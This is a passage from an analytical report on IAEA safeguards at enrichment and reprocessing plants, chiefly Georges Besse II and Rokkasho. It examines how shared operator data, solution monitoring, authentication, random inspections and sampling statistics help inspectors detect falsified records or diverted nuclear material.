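| 24 hours | 3,563 | 8,309 |
| 12 hours | 562 | 1,493 |
| 4 hours | 83 | 310 |
| 2 hours | 8 | 27 |
| 1 hour | 0 | −6 |

For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA's significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. If the hoses that connect a cylinder to the plant weighed nothing, a reading every three hours would keep the false gap at about 37 kilograms, below that threshold. Their weight can make the gap much larger, because inspectors may weigh a cylinder with its hoses attached at one end of the cycle and without them at the other.

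Garner and Whitaker therefore suggest taking an extra reading whenever someone opens or closes a station's door. These readings would record the full and empty weights directly, so the regular readings could be further apart in between, when the operator's secrets are most exposed. The compromise is attractive, but the inspectors would then also depend on the door sensor.

These figures are for an honest operator. Garner and Whitaker did not model an operator trying to hide a diversion within the gap, so three hours is a limit for bookkeeping and is of little use for judging whether fraud would be detected.

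### Georges Besse II

France has put a filtered system into regular use at the Georges Besse II plant in Pierrelatte. The plant, run by the French company Orano, is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* describes how Orano, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA worked on the system from 2008. The paper is by Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, who worked for the French authority and the two inspectorates, so it is an account by the people responsible for the system.

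Under the earlier approach, inspectors came every month, and Orano had to keep every cylinder that had entered the plant or left the process until their next visit. Now Orano shares a weight reading from each load-cell station every 10 minutes. It also supplies readings from its mass spectrometers and from the more precise accountancy scales that weigh each cylinder on its way in or out. The partners limited how often Orano shares data to protect commercial information and the centrifuge design.

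The weights pass through several pieces of the operator's equipment first. Local controllers turn the voltages into digital weights, and the industrial computers that run the stations collect them. The data then go through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, to servers in Euratom's custody. The diode protects Orano, which feared that malicious software might reach the plant through the inspectors' system. For the same reason, Orano maintains a terminal on which the parties scan every update to Euratom's software.

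Once the data are on the servers, Orano can no longer change them to fit a later declaration. An operator who wanted to deceive the inspectors would have to falsify each reading within minutes, before knowing what else the record would need to match.

Software called Inspector Studio then tests whether the data make sense together. Richir, Lebrun and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Functionalities of a Software Tool*, explain that it compares the load cells with the accountancy scales and calculates whether the material entering the process equals the material leaving it. It can also calculate enrichment from weights. If F, P and T are the weights of feed, product and tails, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then

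x(product) = (F × x(feed) − T × x(tails)) / P

Garner and Whitaker's model plant, for example, uses 9,258 tonnes of feed at 0.711 per cent and produces 1,552 tonnes of product and 7,706 tonnes of tails at 0.25 per cent. The formula gives a product enrichment of 3.0 per cent. If the operator declared 3.0 per cent but the formula gave 4 per cent from the weights, inspectors would have a discrepancy to investigate.

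The result is accurate only if the tails figure is, and that figure comes from the plant's reports. If the tails contained 0.20 per cent, the product would be enriched to about 3.25 per cent, but a calculation using the reported 0.25 per cent would still give 3.0. Weights alone would not reveal the difference, and inspectors still take samples.

The IAEA has used the new approach since November 2020 and has cut its inspection effort at the plant by 60 per cent, measured in person-days. Euratom's effort has stayed the same, partly because its inspectors maintain the shared system. The inspectorates now have data on every product and tails cylinder, whereas they used to measure a random selection.

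This is good evidence that a large commercial plant can share operating data without giving up its secrets. It is weaker evidence that the arrangement would work against a state determined to cheat, because France has little to gain from secretly diverting uranium at Pierrelatte. France already has nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards under a voluntary offer, as *Euratom and IAEA Safeguards in France* notes.

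In 2008 the partners considered splitting the load cells' raw signals and judged it unrealistic. Even collecting the data from the computers that run the stations, one step further from the sensors, required considerable expense and cybersecurity work. Vial and colleagues now think that at other plants it would be adequate to take the data from the central system that supervises the whole plant, provided the data reach the inspectors' custody continuously and in real time. They accept this might require additional measures, including having inspectors present.

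Their proposal would save money, but it moves the collection point away from the sensor, which is where Tolk and colleagues want devices to sign data. A central computer handles every weight in the plant, so one change to its software could produce a complete set of false but consistent readings. This would be much harder to do with separate instruments.

### Finding what a filter leaves out

Little can be hidden between readings taken every 10 minutes. In Garner and Whitaker's model, staff need about an hour and a half to connect a cylinder, which then takes days to empty, so nobody could bring one in, empty it and remove it between two readings. The greater danger is that the filter omits a whole station or reports it as empty when it isn't.

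A fixed schedule makes simple omissions easy to find. Each station should produce 144 readings a day, and inspectors learn the number of stations when they check the plant's design, so they know the total to expect. A station that sends nothing leaves a gap, which the operator can hide only by inventing readings.

Inspectors can also use the mass balance to look for omissions. Vial and colleagues argue that any undeclared feed cylinder would cause a visible imbalance, which is true if the filter hides only part of the operation. In the model plant, an average feed cylinder of 11.9 tonnes yields about 2 tonnes of product and 9.9 tonnes of tails. If the filter deleted only the feed, the data would show 11.9 tonnes of product and tails with no source. If it deleted the feed, product and tails, the remaining figures would still balance.

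Inspectors need to see the plant to catch an operator who has falsified the data that consistently. At Georges Besse II they make unannounced visits to check which feed stations are occupied and take samples from the pipes. A cylinder at a station that is empty according to the data would expose the deception. In the model plant, two undeclared feed cylinders could produce a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium, and would occupy one station for about ten days. If inspectors made six visits a year on unpredictable days, the chance that at least one fell within those ten days would be about 15 per cent. The visits may deter some operators, but they offer little protection if all the data come from software the operator controls.

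A stronger defence would be to number and sign the readings before they reach the filter, as the seals at K-Area did. For example, a load cell could number and sign one reading every minute. The filter would pass on numbers 10, 20, 30 and so on, and block the rest so that inspectors never see them. Inspectors would notice if number 40 were missing, and the operator could not forge a replacement. The filter would have to pass on the selected readings unchanged, and the plant would need load cells that can sign. Damico doubted that existing plant systems could carry such data, so the method suits new plants better than old ones.

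The complete record could also stay at the plant. In 2010 *Using Process Load Cell Information for IAEA Safeguards at Enrichment Plants* separated the question of where on the site the IAEA takes custody of data from the question of how much data may leave. An operator might let inspectors hold the full record under seal in a room at the plant and send only the filtered part to headquarters. During a visit, inspectors could pick an hour at random and check that the filtered data matched the full record. The operator would have to let inspectors sometimes see an hour of detailed readings, but it could insist that they take no copies away.

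Sandia National Laboratories has also proposed secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic technique that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to one another. The inspectorate might learn that a plant's weights balanced without receiving any of them. This could replace the filter as a way of protecting secrets, but the operator would still supply the inputs, and false or incomplete weights would balance just as well.

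## Comparing evidence from several sources, and the order of disclosure

An operator who controls all the weights can falsify them so that they balance. The operator will find it harder to make the false weights agree with records that it does not control, or would have to falsify one at a time. Inspectors look for such records when they cannot authenticate every instrument.

The 25 strip charts at Karlsruhe could be checked against one another. If the operator had secretly drained 50 litres of solution from one tank, that tank's chart would have shown a fall in level with no matching rise on any other chart. To hide the loss, staff would have had to alter that trace and the traces of the tanks downstream, which would have received 50 litres too little. They would have had to do this at the right moments, while the paper was moving, and make their handwritten logbooks agree.

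The plant's size also helped. Ehinger and Johnson write that inspectors could learn their way around Karlsruhe fairly easily and tell routine work from anything that needed a closer look. A forged chart therefore also had to match what an experienced inspector saw in the building. The protection was weaker at the last tank in the line, where hiding a loss might have required only one false trace.

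### Tanks that check one another

Solution monitoring does the same job with sensors and software. Large plants need it because even the most optimistic methods of frequent accountancy have a low probability of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium at a plant the size of Rokkasho, according to *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring*.

A common instrument blows air slowly through two thin "dip tubes" whose open ends sit at different depths in the tank. The pressure needed to push air out of a tube equals the pressure of the liquid above its end. If the ends are 0.5 metres apart and the two pressures differ by 6,400 pascals, the density of the liquid is

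6,400 / (9.81 × 0.5) ≈ 1,305 kilograms per cubic metre

where 9.81 is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pressure in the deeper tube is 25,600 pascals above that of the air over the liquid, its end is 25,600 / (1,305 × 9.81), or 2 metres, below the surface. A calibration of the tank converts this depth to a volume.

According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019), the software picks out events in these readings, such as a tank emptying, and compares each with a reference pattern. It also calculates how much liquid left one tank and checks that the same amount reached the next.

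Checking level, density and timing together limits what an operator can hide. Removing solution lowers the level. Topping up the tank with acid restores the level but changes the density, and moving the liquid at an undeclared time produces an event that isn't on the schedule. An operator who topped up with a plutonium-free liquid of exactly the right density could still keep the pressure readings normal, so inspectors also need chemical samples.

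### Suzuki and Burr's "self-authentication"

The IAEA might be able to authenticate the readings from a few tanks and infer that the rest are correct, if accurate readings from one tank constrain the possible readings from its neighbours. At Rokkasho, the IAEA takes its own pressure signal from 12 tanks, but for another 80 it depends on signals split from the operator's instruments. Suzuki and Burr (2009), in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*, examined whether transfers between the two kinds of tank could expose false readings.

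Suzuki and Burr modelled four tanks in a row and treated only tanks 1 and 4 as authenticated. They used equations for the flow of nitric acid, uranium and plutonium to predict what every tank should contain. They then ran 1,000 simulations with random measurement errors and looked for readings that differed from the prediction by more than those errors would explain.

When someone steadily removed solution from tank 2, the volumes in tanks 2 and 3 were abnormally low. When the diverter replaced the solution with nitric acid, the volumes looked normal, but the diversion was still detectable because the density and the concentrations of plutonium and uranium fell in both tanks.

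This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the abnormal readings were in tanks 2 and 3, where the operator could have altered them. Suzuki and Burr acknowledge that a longer run of unauthenticated tanks would make falsification harder to detect from the authenticated tank at the end, and they conclude that this kind of monitoring may not be adequate for such a run.

The method worked better when liquid moved in batches. Suzuki and Burr simulated four abrupt diversions from tank 2, each within a single batch, while the operator masked the effect in tank 3. Tank 4 then received visibly less liquid than it should have. The operator could falsify the readings of the tanks in between, but not the amount of liquid that arrived.

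Small losses over a long period were much harder to find. Suzuki and Burr followed 30 batches over a year and added up the differences between what one tank sent and the next received. Each tank had a systematic error, such as a slight miscalibration, that stayed the same from batch to batch. These errors pushed the totals up or down unpredictably and hid the falsification.

A simple example shows why. Suppose an operator removes 3 litres from every 1,000-litre batch, or 90 litres over 30 batches. If each tank's volume reading has a random error of 2 litres, the expected spread in the total difference between two tanks is

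√30 × √(2² + 2²) ≈ 15 litres

and 90 litres would stand out. But if each tank has an unknown calibration error of about 2 litres instead, the same error recurs in every batch and the spread is

30 × √(2² + 2²) ≈ 85 litres

so a gap of 90 litres would be unremarkable. Waiting for more batches would not help, because the loss and the calibration error grow at the same rate.

Suzuki and Burr were also studying a way to estimate each tank's systematic error and subtract it. This could work if the operator was honest while the inspectors collected the data for the estimate. If the operator falsified data from the start, the falsification would look like part of the error, and the inspectors would subtract it too.

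Finally, Suzuki and Burr used game theory to ask whether an operator would be afraid to falsify data. In their model, the operator could behave legally, divert material within the measurement error, or divert it and falsify the records. The operator was more likely to behave legally at authenticated tank 4 than at unauthenticated tank 3, but raising the operator's assumed fear of detection did not make falsification at tank 3 less likely. The payoffs were assumptions, so the result is weak evidence about real operators, and Suzuki and Burr call for further study. They still strongly believe that solution monitoring could replace accountancy in some contested areas of safeguards, though their results on slow diversion give little support for that.

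### When one program can alter every record

In its 2019 guidance, the IAEA accepts that it may not need to authenticate a sensor if it can compare that sensor's data with data from independent or authenticated sensors. That condition matters more in a digital plant than it did at Karlsruhe.

If one computer collects all the readings, a forger can hide a diversion with the same equations that Suzuki and Burr used to detect one. A program could calculate what every tank would have shown if nobody had taken anything, add realistic noise and report the result. Once the program worked for four tanks, extending it to a hundred would take little more effort. The number of sensors that agree is then a poor guide to how hard the readings were to forge, so inspectors should ask how many separately protected things someone would have had to alter.

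| Where inspectors get data on 25 tanks | What an operator must do to hide a sudden loss |
|---|---|
| Separate pen recorders | Redraw the trace for each affected tank as the paper moves |
| Signals split near each sensor | Tamper with each affected sensor or cable, in step |
| The plant's central computer | Change one program |
| The central computer, plus an authenticated tank downstream | Change the program and replace the missing liquid before it reaches that tank |

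An operator can therefore falsify all the compared data consistently with little effort if the data pass through a point it controls. The Karlsruhe argument still partly holds if inspectors collect signals before that point, as they do from Rokkasho's 80 split instruments.

Digital records have advantages for inspectors. Inspectors' software can check every transfer, whereas people at Karlsruhe copied selected events by hand. If the readings go straight into the inspectors' custody, as at Georges Besse II, a forger's program would also have to produce readings consistent with events that had not happened yet, including breakdowns and unscheduled maintenance. This makes forgery harder, but inspectors have no good way to measure how much harder it is for a state with skilled programmers.

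### Declaring before seeing the inspectors' reading

A comparison also loses its value if one side has seen the other's answer, so the IAEA generally withholds its readings until the operator has made its declaration. Tolk and Zendel point out that an operator who saw the readings first could exploit the error present in every measurement. Ehinger and Johnson would normally withhold the readings from the state as well.

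Suppose an item weighs 2,000 kilograms, and the operator and the inspectors weigh it on separate scales. Each scale has a standard error of 0.1 per cent, or 2 kilograms. If neither side knows the other's result, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 kilograms

An honest operator's declaration will be within 2.8 kilograms of the inspectors' reading about two-thirds of the time, and within 5.5 kilograms about 95 per cent of the time. An operator who has seen the reading can copy it exactly, in which case the inspectors learn nothing about the operator's scale from the match.

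An operator who sees the inspectors' readings before declaring can also exploit their errors. Suppose the inspectors' scale reads 3 kilograms low and they do not know it. If an honest operator declares first, the declarations will exceed the readings by about 3 kilograms on average. Over 100 items, chance alone would rarely move the average difference by more than about half a kilogram, so the inspectors would soon realize that one of the scales was wrong. But an operator who saw the low readings first could declare them as the true weights. The average difference would then be zero, and 300 kilograms of material would be missing from the books, so someone could remove it without the books showing a loss.

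Controlling the order of disclosure is much safer than looking for suspiciously close agreement afterwards. If both sides round to the nearest kilogram, honest weighings will match exactly about 14 per cent of the time, so ten exact matches in a row would happen by chance only about three times in a billion. But a careful cheat would avoid exact matches by adding a few kilograms to some declarations and subtracting a few from others.

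The order also affects how well the inspectors' statistical tests work. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA's plans assume that inspectors investigate any difference that exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 8.5 kilograms in this example, an operator who knew the readings could understate every item by 8 kilograms without prompting an investigation.

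A further test on the differences as a group would detect that. It can also detect an operator who declares without seeing the inspectors' readings and understates each of 100 items by 1 kilogram. Almost none of those items would exceed the threshold, but the total would be 100 kilograms too low, against an expected spread of 28 kilograms. But the test depends on the errors being mostly random, and an operator who copies the inspectors' readings will pass it.

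To withhold a reading from the operator, inspectors must encrypt it before it leaves the tamper-indicating enclosure. Tolk and Zendel regard any data that leave the enclosure unencrypted as already shared. A signature alone is not enough, because the operator could still read the data before writing the declaration.

### Mailboxes and random samples

An operator should also declare before knowing which items the inspectors will check. Otherwise it could be honest about those and falsify the rest.

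Suppose a factory has made 500 fuel assemblies, each with 15 kilograms of uranium-235. To hide the loss of 75 kilograms, the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, the operator would have to falsify five of them completely. If inspectors measure a random 13 per cent of the assemblies, the chance that they will find at least one of the five is about

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 50 per cent

To raise the chance to 95 per cent, they would have to measure about 45 per cent. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, give the standard IAEA formula for the number of items to measure:

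n = N × (1 − β^(1/m))

Here N is the number of items, m is the number that the operator would have to falsify, and β is the inspectors' accepted chance of missing all the falsified items. With N = 500, m = 5 and β = 0.5, n is 65, or 13 per cent of the items. The calculation assumes that inspectors will recognize a falsified item when they measure it. If the operator takes a little from many assemblies, the sample will almost certainly include some of them, but only a precise measurement will show that anything is missing.

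Inspectors also cannot sample products that a factory has already shipped. To deal with this, the operator usually declares items every day in a secure computer, called a mailbox, and cannot withdraw the declarations. The operator also agrees to keep each item on site for a fixed period. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check the declared items that are still there. Because the operator did not know when they would come, the results also provide some evidence about the items that came and went between visits.

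When inspectors visit less often, the operator must hold cylinders for longer. For a medium-sized enrichment plant and a 50 per cent chance of detection, Boyer and colleagues calculate that six inspections a year would require the operator to hold cylinders for 32 days. The period falls to 14 days with 14 inspections and 11 days with 18. They favor 10 to 14 inspections as a compromise between the operator's storage costs and the IAEA's travel.

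Several factories have tried the method. Sanborn and Lu's *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection* describes a trial at a General Electric fuel plant in the United States in 1989 and 1990, with two hours' notice. The IAEA did not meet its goal of verifying the entire flow, apparently in part because the trial had no mailbox.

A Westinghouse plant corrected this in 1993. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes how staff made daily declarations for six months while IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced eight times. The trial largely succeeded, but Sanborn and Lu report that a small percentage of items left the plant or went into the process before anyone could check them. An operator who knew which items would move quickly could falsify those.

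In a Swedish trial in 1995 and 1996, the operator declared its plans a week ahead and inspectors could reach the process within 30 minutes. But the inspectors verified material by customer order, so the operator could have moved material between orders to cover a gap. They also had too few resources for an adequate chance of detection. Kumakura reports in *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that fuel plants in Japan have since routinely used short-notice inspections with a mailbox.

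### Visits that catch slow diversions

Random visits can also reveal activity that appears in no declaration. Boyer and colleagues consider an enrichment plant that has understated its capacity by 20 per cent and uses the excess to enrich undeclared uranium. It would need 19 days to produce a significant quantity. They assume that the operator would avoid the two weeks of the annual inventory, leaving 351 days to choose from. If inspectors make 13 random visits, the chance that at least one falls on a day when undeclared cylinders are connected is

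1 − (1 − 19/351)¹³ ≈ 51 per cent

An operator who used only half the excess capacity would need about 37 days, and the chance of detection would rise to about 77 per cent. Going slowly helps an operator hide from solution monitoring but makes a random visit more likely to catch the diversion. The two methods are therefore more useful together, provided that the inspector can see the diversion on arrival. An inspector can easily see an undeclared cylinder at a feed station, but would have to bring an independent instrument to discover that a pressure gauge has read slightly low for a year.

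### What comparison cannot catch

Comparing measurements from different tanks would not reveal that someone had taken solution from a pipe upstream of the first monitored tank, because the measurements would still agree with each other. To rule out such a diversion, inspectors have to check the plant's pipes against its design and make sure that nobody changes them later. Comparison can also miss an error that affects every sample. At Karlsruhe, the filter removed plutonium from every sample that passed through it, so comparing the results from those samples would not have revealed the loss.

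Records can disagree for innocent reasons. The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency between an operator's records, a state's reports and what inspectors observe. It looks for a satisfactory explanation, and may conclude that declared material is missing only if it cannot find one. A plant with many leaks, late entries and badly calibrated gauges will produce many discrepancies, which makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide a real loss among them. Inspectors therefore have reason to care about how well the plant keeps its ordinary records, as well as whether its operator is honest.

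Even short notice gives an operator time to undo some kinds of cheating. Boyer and colleagues worried that staff might disconnect undeclared cylinders between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival at the feed stations. They suggested cameras that the IAEA could switch on as soon as it announced the visit. Disconnecting a heavy cylinder takes time and people, and a camera can record the work. But an operator who had used software to falsify readings could undo the change in seconds, and a camera would not show it. The inspectors' best chance of detecting this would be to compare what they found on arrival with false readings they already held.

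## Rokkasho, where joint use was tried across a whole plant

At Rokkasho, in northern Japan, inspectors combine most of these methods and share equipment with the state authority or the operator in almost every part of the plant. The IAEA began preparing in 1987. The closest precedent was the plant at Tokai, which could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year, compared with the 800 planned for Rokkasho.

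The LASCAR forum shaped the approach. Its experts came from governments, laboratories and companies in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and from the IAEA and the European Commission. Japan's government paid much of the cost. The forum accepted authenticated operator instruments where necessary, and recommended computerized data collection and an on-site laboratory for inspectors' samples.

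Ehinger and Johnson are inconsistent about how strongly the LASCAR forum favored sharing. Their list of its findings calls independent systems preferable, but they later write that it recommended joint-use systems, "and preferably operator systems". *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) omits that phrase and says the forum wanted the IAEA and the state to share where possible, and the operator to join them in some instances. The forum probably wanted independence in principle but expected that the IAEA could seldom afford it. Johnson and Ehinger think the agency could not afford to equip a large commercial reprocessing plant.

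### Who shares what

The plant has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems, which produce hundreds of signals. Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 groups of equipment. The IAEA shares 12 of them with the Japanese state authority alone and five with both the authority and the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL). It does not share the remaining group, a portable kit for checking bottles of uranium oxide.

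Most joint use at Rokkasho is therefore between two inspectorates. But even where JNFL does not receive the data, the result may depend on something JNFL built or declared.

| Equipment | Who uses the data | What the result also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Precise pressure sensors on the 12 most important tanks | IAEA and state | The tanks' dip tubes |
| Sensors on 80 other process vessels | IAEA, state and JNFL | JNFL's own pressure sensors, whose signals are split |
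| 142 neutron detectors on the glove boxes that handle plutonium powder | IAEA, state and JNFL | Analysis of the solution that feeds the process |
| Counter for finished canisters of powder | IAEA and state | JNFL's figures for the mix of plutonium isotopes, which separate detectors check |
| Counter for crates of low-activity waste | IAEA, state and JNFL | JNFL's figures for the ratio of plutonium to curium |

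The waste counter is an example of this dependence. It detects neutrons from curium, an element that accompanies plutonium in spent fuel, and the inspectors estimate the amount of plutonium from the ratio of plutonium to curium. If JNFL gives a ratio of 100 to 1 and the true ratio is 150 to 1, the estimate will miss a third of the plutonium even if nobody has tampered with the counter. For the metal casings left after the fuel is dissolved, the inspectors' laboratory determines the ratio from a sample, so they do not have to rely on JNFL's figure.

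JNFL also has two cameras of its own on each line that carries spent fuel to the shearing machine. Inspectors can use them to read an assembly's identity number just before the machine cuts it up, but nobody had authenticated these cameras when Ehinger and Johnson wrote. Under Tolk and Zendel's grades, the pictures would be good only for a consistency check. The inspectorates' own cameras and radiation detectors record each assembly passing along the same lines, so a false picture from JNFL's cameras could more easily misidentify an assembly than hide its passage.

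The IAEA had planned to share JNFL's system for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but dropped the plan because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the system. Inspectors instead choose drums at random from JNFL's list and measure them again with a gamma-ray detector on a trolley. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes, and the expected detection limit is below 1 gram of plutonium. This is the external authentication that Hatcher and colleagues described in 1982. It suits waste drums because inspectors can wheel a detector up to them, which they cannot do with a tank behind a concrete wall.

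### Calibrating the tanks

A protected pressure sensor will still give a false volume if someone has falsified the tank's calibration. To calibrate a tank, workers add liquid from a vessel of known size and record the pressure after each addition. If the vessel actually delivered 101 litres for every 100 recorded, every later volume measurement would be about 1 per cent too low.

JNFL's control system monitors hundreds of vessels. The IAEA decided that just under 100 of them mattered for safeguards, and it checked calibration more thoroughly for the more important ones. For the least important, it used JNFL's data to calculate its own equations. For more important vessels, inspectors watched at least one calibration run and recorded the data themselves. For the most important, they fully inspected three runs.

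Grading the vessels by importance reduced work that Ehinger and Johnson call cumbersome and slow, but it left the least important vessels weakly protected. Inspectors who recalculate an equation from JNFL's data can find arithmetic mistakes but not false entries in the data. Comparing transfers between tanks could expose a false entry, because a tank that read 1 per cent low would appear to send 990 litres to a neighbour that received 1,000.

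Inspectors will find it hard to repeat the original calibrations. Workers often set up the calibration equipment inside cells that nobody can enter once the plant is running. Later checks have to use pipes that lead in from accessible aisles, which may not be the pipes used originally. If the results differ, inspectors will have to work out whether the tank or the pipe caused the difference. Ehinger and Johnson recommend building permanent calibration equipment into future plants.

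The plant makes its first accurate measurement of the dissolved fuel in the input accountability tank. This was the most important tank, and it had a fault that no seal or signature would have revealed. The Japanese had built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how it worked. But commissioning of the real tank, before any radioactive material went in, showed that air was collecting under protective sheaths around the dip tubes and distorting the pressure readings. JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. An independent pressure sensor on the same tubes would have repeated the error, because the fault was in the tank.

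During commissioning, the IAEA's precise sensors measured volumes to within 0.05 per cent. If Rokkasho produced 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and every measurement was off by that much in the same direction, the error would total 4 kilograms a year, half a significant quantity. Errors in the chemical analysis would add to this.

### Following a vial through the operator's machinery

Inspectors also need a sample of the liquid in a tank to calculate how much plutonium it holds. They share JNFL's automatic sampling machinery, and the IAEA added an "automatic sampling authentication system" to track their samples through it.

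Each sample travels in a "jug", a plastic vial inside a protective cartridge. The vial contains a vacuum and has a rubber-like seal. The inspectors' jugs start in a dedicated feeding machine, and JNFL gives the command to send them, following a schedule from the inspectorates. Each jug travels through aluminium pipes at 20 metres per second to one of 23 sampling benches, where a needle pierces the seal and the vacuum draws in solution from the chosen tank. The filled jug then goes to the inspectors' laboratory.

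JNFL has detectors along the pipes to check the routing and find jams. The inspectorates installed their own at strategic points. The inspectorates' detectors track each empty jug to the bench and each full one to the laboratory, record the flight times, and distinguish the inspectors' jugs from those going to JNFL's laboratory. For example, a jug should travel a 300-metre route in 15 seconds. Stopping it for 15 seconds to replace the vial would double the flight time.

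The approach resembles the one at the Fast Critical Assembly, where a few trusted controllers monitored a much larger system. At Rokkasho, the inspectorates could let JNFL control most of the pipes and benches because they had an independent record of where each jug went.

But a flight time cannot show what is in the vial. One bench can sample up to 24 vessels, so inspectors also have to know that each needle still connects to the declared tank. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the authentication system covers this too, but they want designers to re-examine sampling systems for tampering and evaporation. If a sample loses 1 per cent of its volume to evaporation, it will appear to contain about 1 per cent more plutonium per litre.

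Sharing equipment also limited how the IAEA could inspect. JNFL's machinery can sample only a few vessels at once, and using it takes considerable advance planning. Inspectors could not collect enough random samples for a monthly check of the whole inventory, so the IAEA switched to smaller checks about every ten days. The advance planning also makes surprise samples difficult. Authentication would not solve either problem, because the machinery was working as designed.

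### A laboratory shared with the state

The IAEA and Japan have jointly operated the on-site laboratory since 2005, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). The Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that does most of the state's safeguards inspections, represents Japan in the laboratory. Its staff and IAEA staff analyse samples together or separately, and each organization evaluates the results for itself.

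The laboratory gives inspectors quick results and shortens the journey during which someone might tamper with a sample. Inspectors can also analyse larger amounts of material, in solution, than they could with the dried samples they would otherwise send to Austria. JNFL has fewer radioactive shipments to prepare, and the leftover solution can go back into the plant.

Separate evaluation does not make the conclusions fully independent. If the state's staff secretly altered a shared instrument, both organizations would evaluate the same false result. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want procedures that protect the samples, control every measuring system and its software, and specify which data the state may see.

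The laboratory could also become a bottleneck. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), who work for JNFL, explain in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that if it were unavailable while the plant was running, there would be too many samples to ship elsewhere. JNFL has therefore agreed to work with the IAEA and the state on using JNFL's own laboratory as a backup. Inspectors would then depend on the laboratory whose results they are supposed to verify, and Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai acknowledge that authenticating the samples and the analytical procedures would be a challenge.

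Inspectors would at least know JNFL's laboratory well, because the IAEA and the Japanese authorities have jointly reviewed its chemical analyses since 2012. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes how reviewers read the quality-control documents, watch demonstrations and compare JNFL's results with those of other laboratories. These reviews can show that the staff can measure plutonium accurately. To be confident that the staff reported what they measured, inspectors would need other evidence, such as samples whose contents only the inspectors knew.

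### The argument over retrofits

Ehinger and Johnson's main criticism is that most systems at Rokkasho had "little, if any, authentication features" in their original design. They report that adding these features later raised the total cost significantly, but they give no figures. A year later, Johnson and Ehinger repeat the finding but apply it specifically to joint-use systems.

JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary designs very early, but the agency could not yet say what equipment it needed or what its overall approach would be. JNFL's contracts also made the design very difficult to change. The IAEA also started developing the inspectors' central data system much too late, and the parties then had to make costly changes to how JNFL formatted and sent its declarations.

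From this experience, Ehinger and Johnson "highly recommended" that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have independent instruments wherever possible. A year later they wrote only that independent systems "may be a better choice when possible".

Ehinger and Johnson conclude only that IAEA ownership "might have been more practical and less expensive". This softer wording fits the evidence better, because they also believe that early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided the retrofits. If they are right, the high cost at Rokkasho is a reason to design authentication in from the start, but it is little evidence of whether well-planned sharing costs more than separate equipment. The IAEA would also have had to protect its own instruments in JNFL's building, and they want outside vulnerability tests for those as well.

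They also concede that physical constraints will always force the parties to share some systems. Rokkasho's sampling machinery is probably one such system, since a second sampling network would need its own pipes into the cells and its own benches.

JNFL saw sharing as a way to save money. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, a 2019 conference paper by staff of JNFL and the American company Orano Federal Services, gives the operator's view. JNFL studied ways of building inspection requirements into the plant to reduce installation and maintenance costs. It chose to split the signals from its own equipment, with authentication, and send a copy to the inspectors.

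Both accounts may be right. An operator that splits a signal avoids installing and maintaining a second sensor, while the inspectorate may have to pay a lot to make the shared signal trustworthy. Finding out whether sharing saved money overall would require adding up both sides' costs, which is harder at Rokkasho because the IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL all contributed. The party that pays for an instrument also need not own it, so Japan could in principle have paid for more instruments that the IAEA controlled.

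Johnson later wrote a more favorable account with co-authors from JNFL, the IAEA and the Nuclear Material Control Center. *Collaboration Between the IAEA, Japan State Authorities, and JNFL on the Implementation* (Johnson, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2016) calls Rokkasho a successful example of collaboration. This is compatible with the earlier criticism, since people can cooperate well on a system that costs too much. But three of the four organizations represented were responsible for the project, so their judgement of its success is not independent.

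### Sharing again next door

The same parties have chosen joint use again for J-MOX, a factory under construction on the same site that will turn Rokkasho's plutonium into reactor fuel. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes plans for more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. The IAEA first drafted this approach in 2006, three years before Ehinger and Johnson published their recommendation, so the original choice was not a response to it. But Chew and colleagues, writing for the IAEA, the state authority and JNFL, still say that nobody could safeguard such a plant without sharing resources.

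Since early 2006, a new procedure has required a joint technical committee to review shared equipment and software at each stage of development, from the requirements to the test results. Developers may not start the next stage until the committee approves. These reviews should catch a missing security feature while it is still cheap to add.

As of 2024, the IAEA was still working out how to securely split the signals from a system that measures plutonium left in the glove boxes, and how to authenticate the data. JNFL will own the system, and Los Alamos National Laboratory is developing it under contract to JNFL. The IAEA has asked for support to work with Los Alamos on the joint-use method. Involving the developers should help the IAEA get its requirements into the design, but somebody else should then carry out the vulnerability assessment.

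### A plant that has not opened

Rokkasho has not yet begun commercial operation. JNFL has postponed the plant's completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the current deadline is the end of March 2027. The governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant stands, has said that completion "will definitely be delayed" again. The national government has kept to the deadline.

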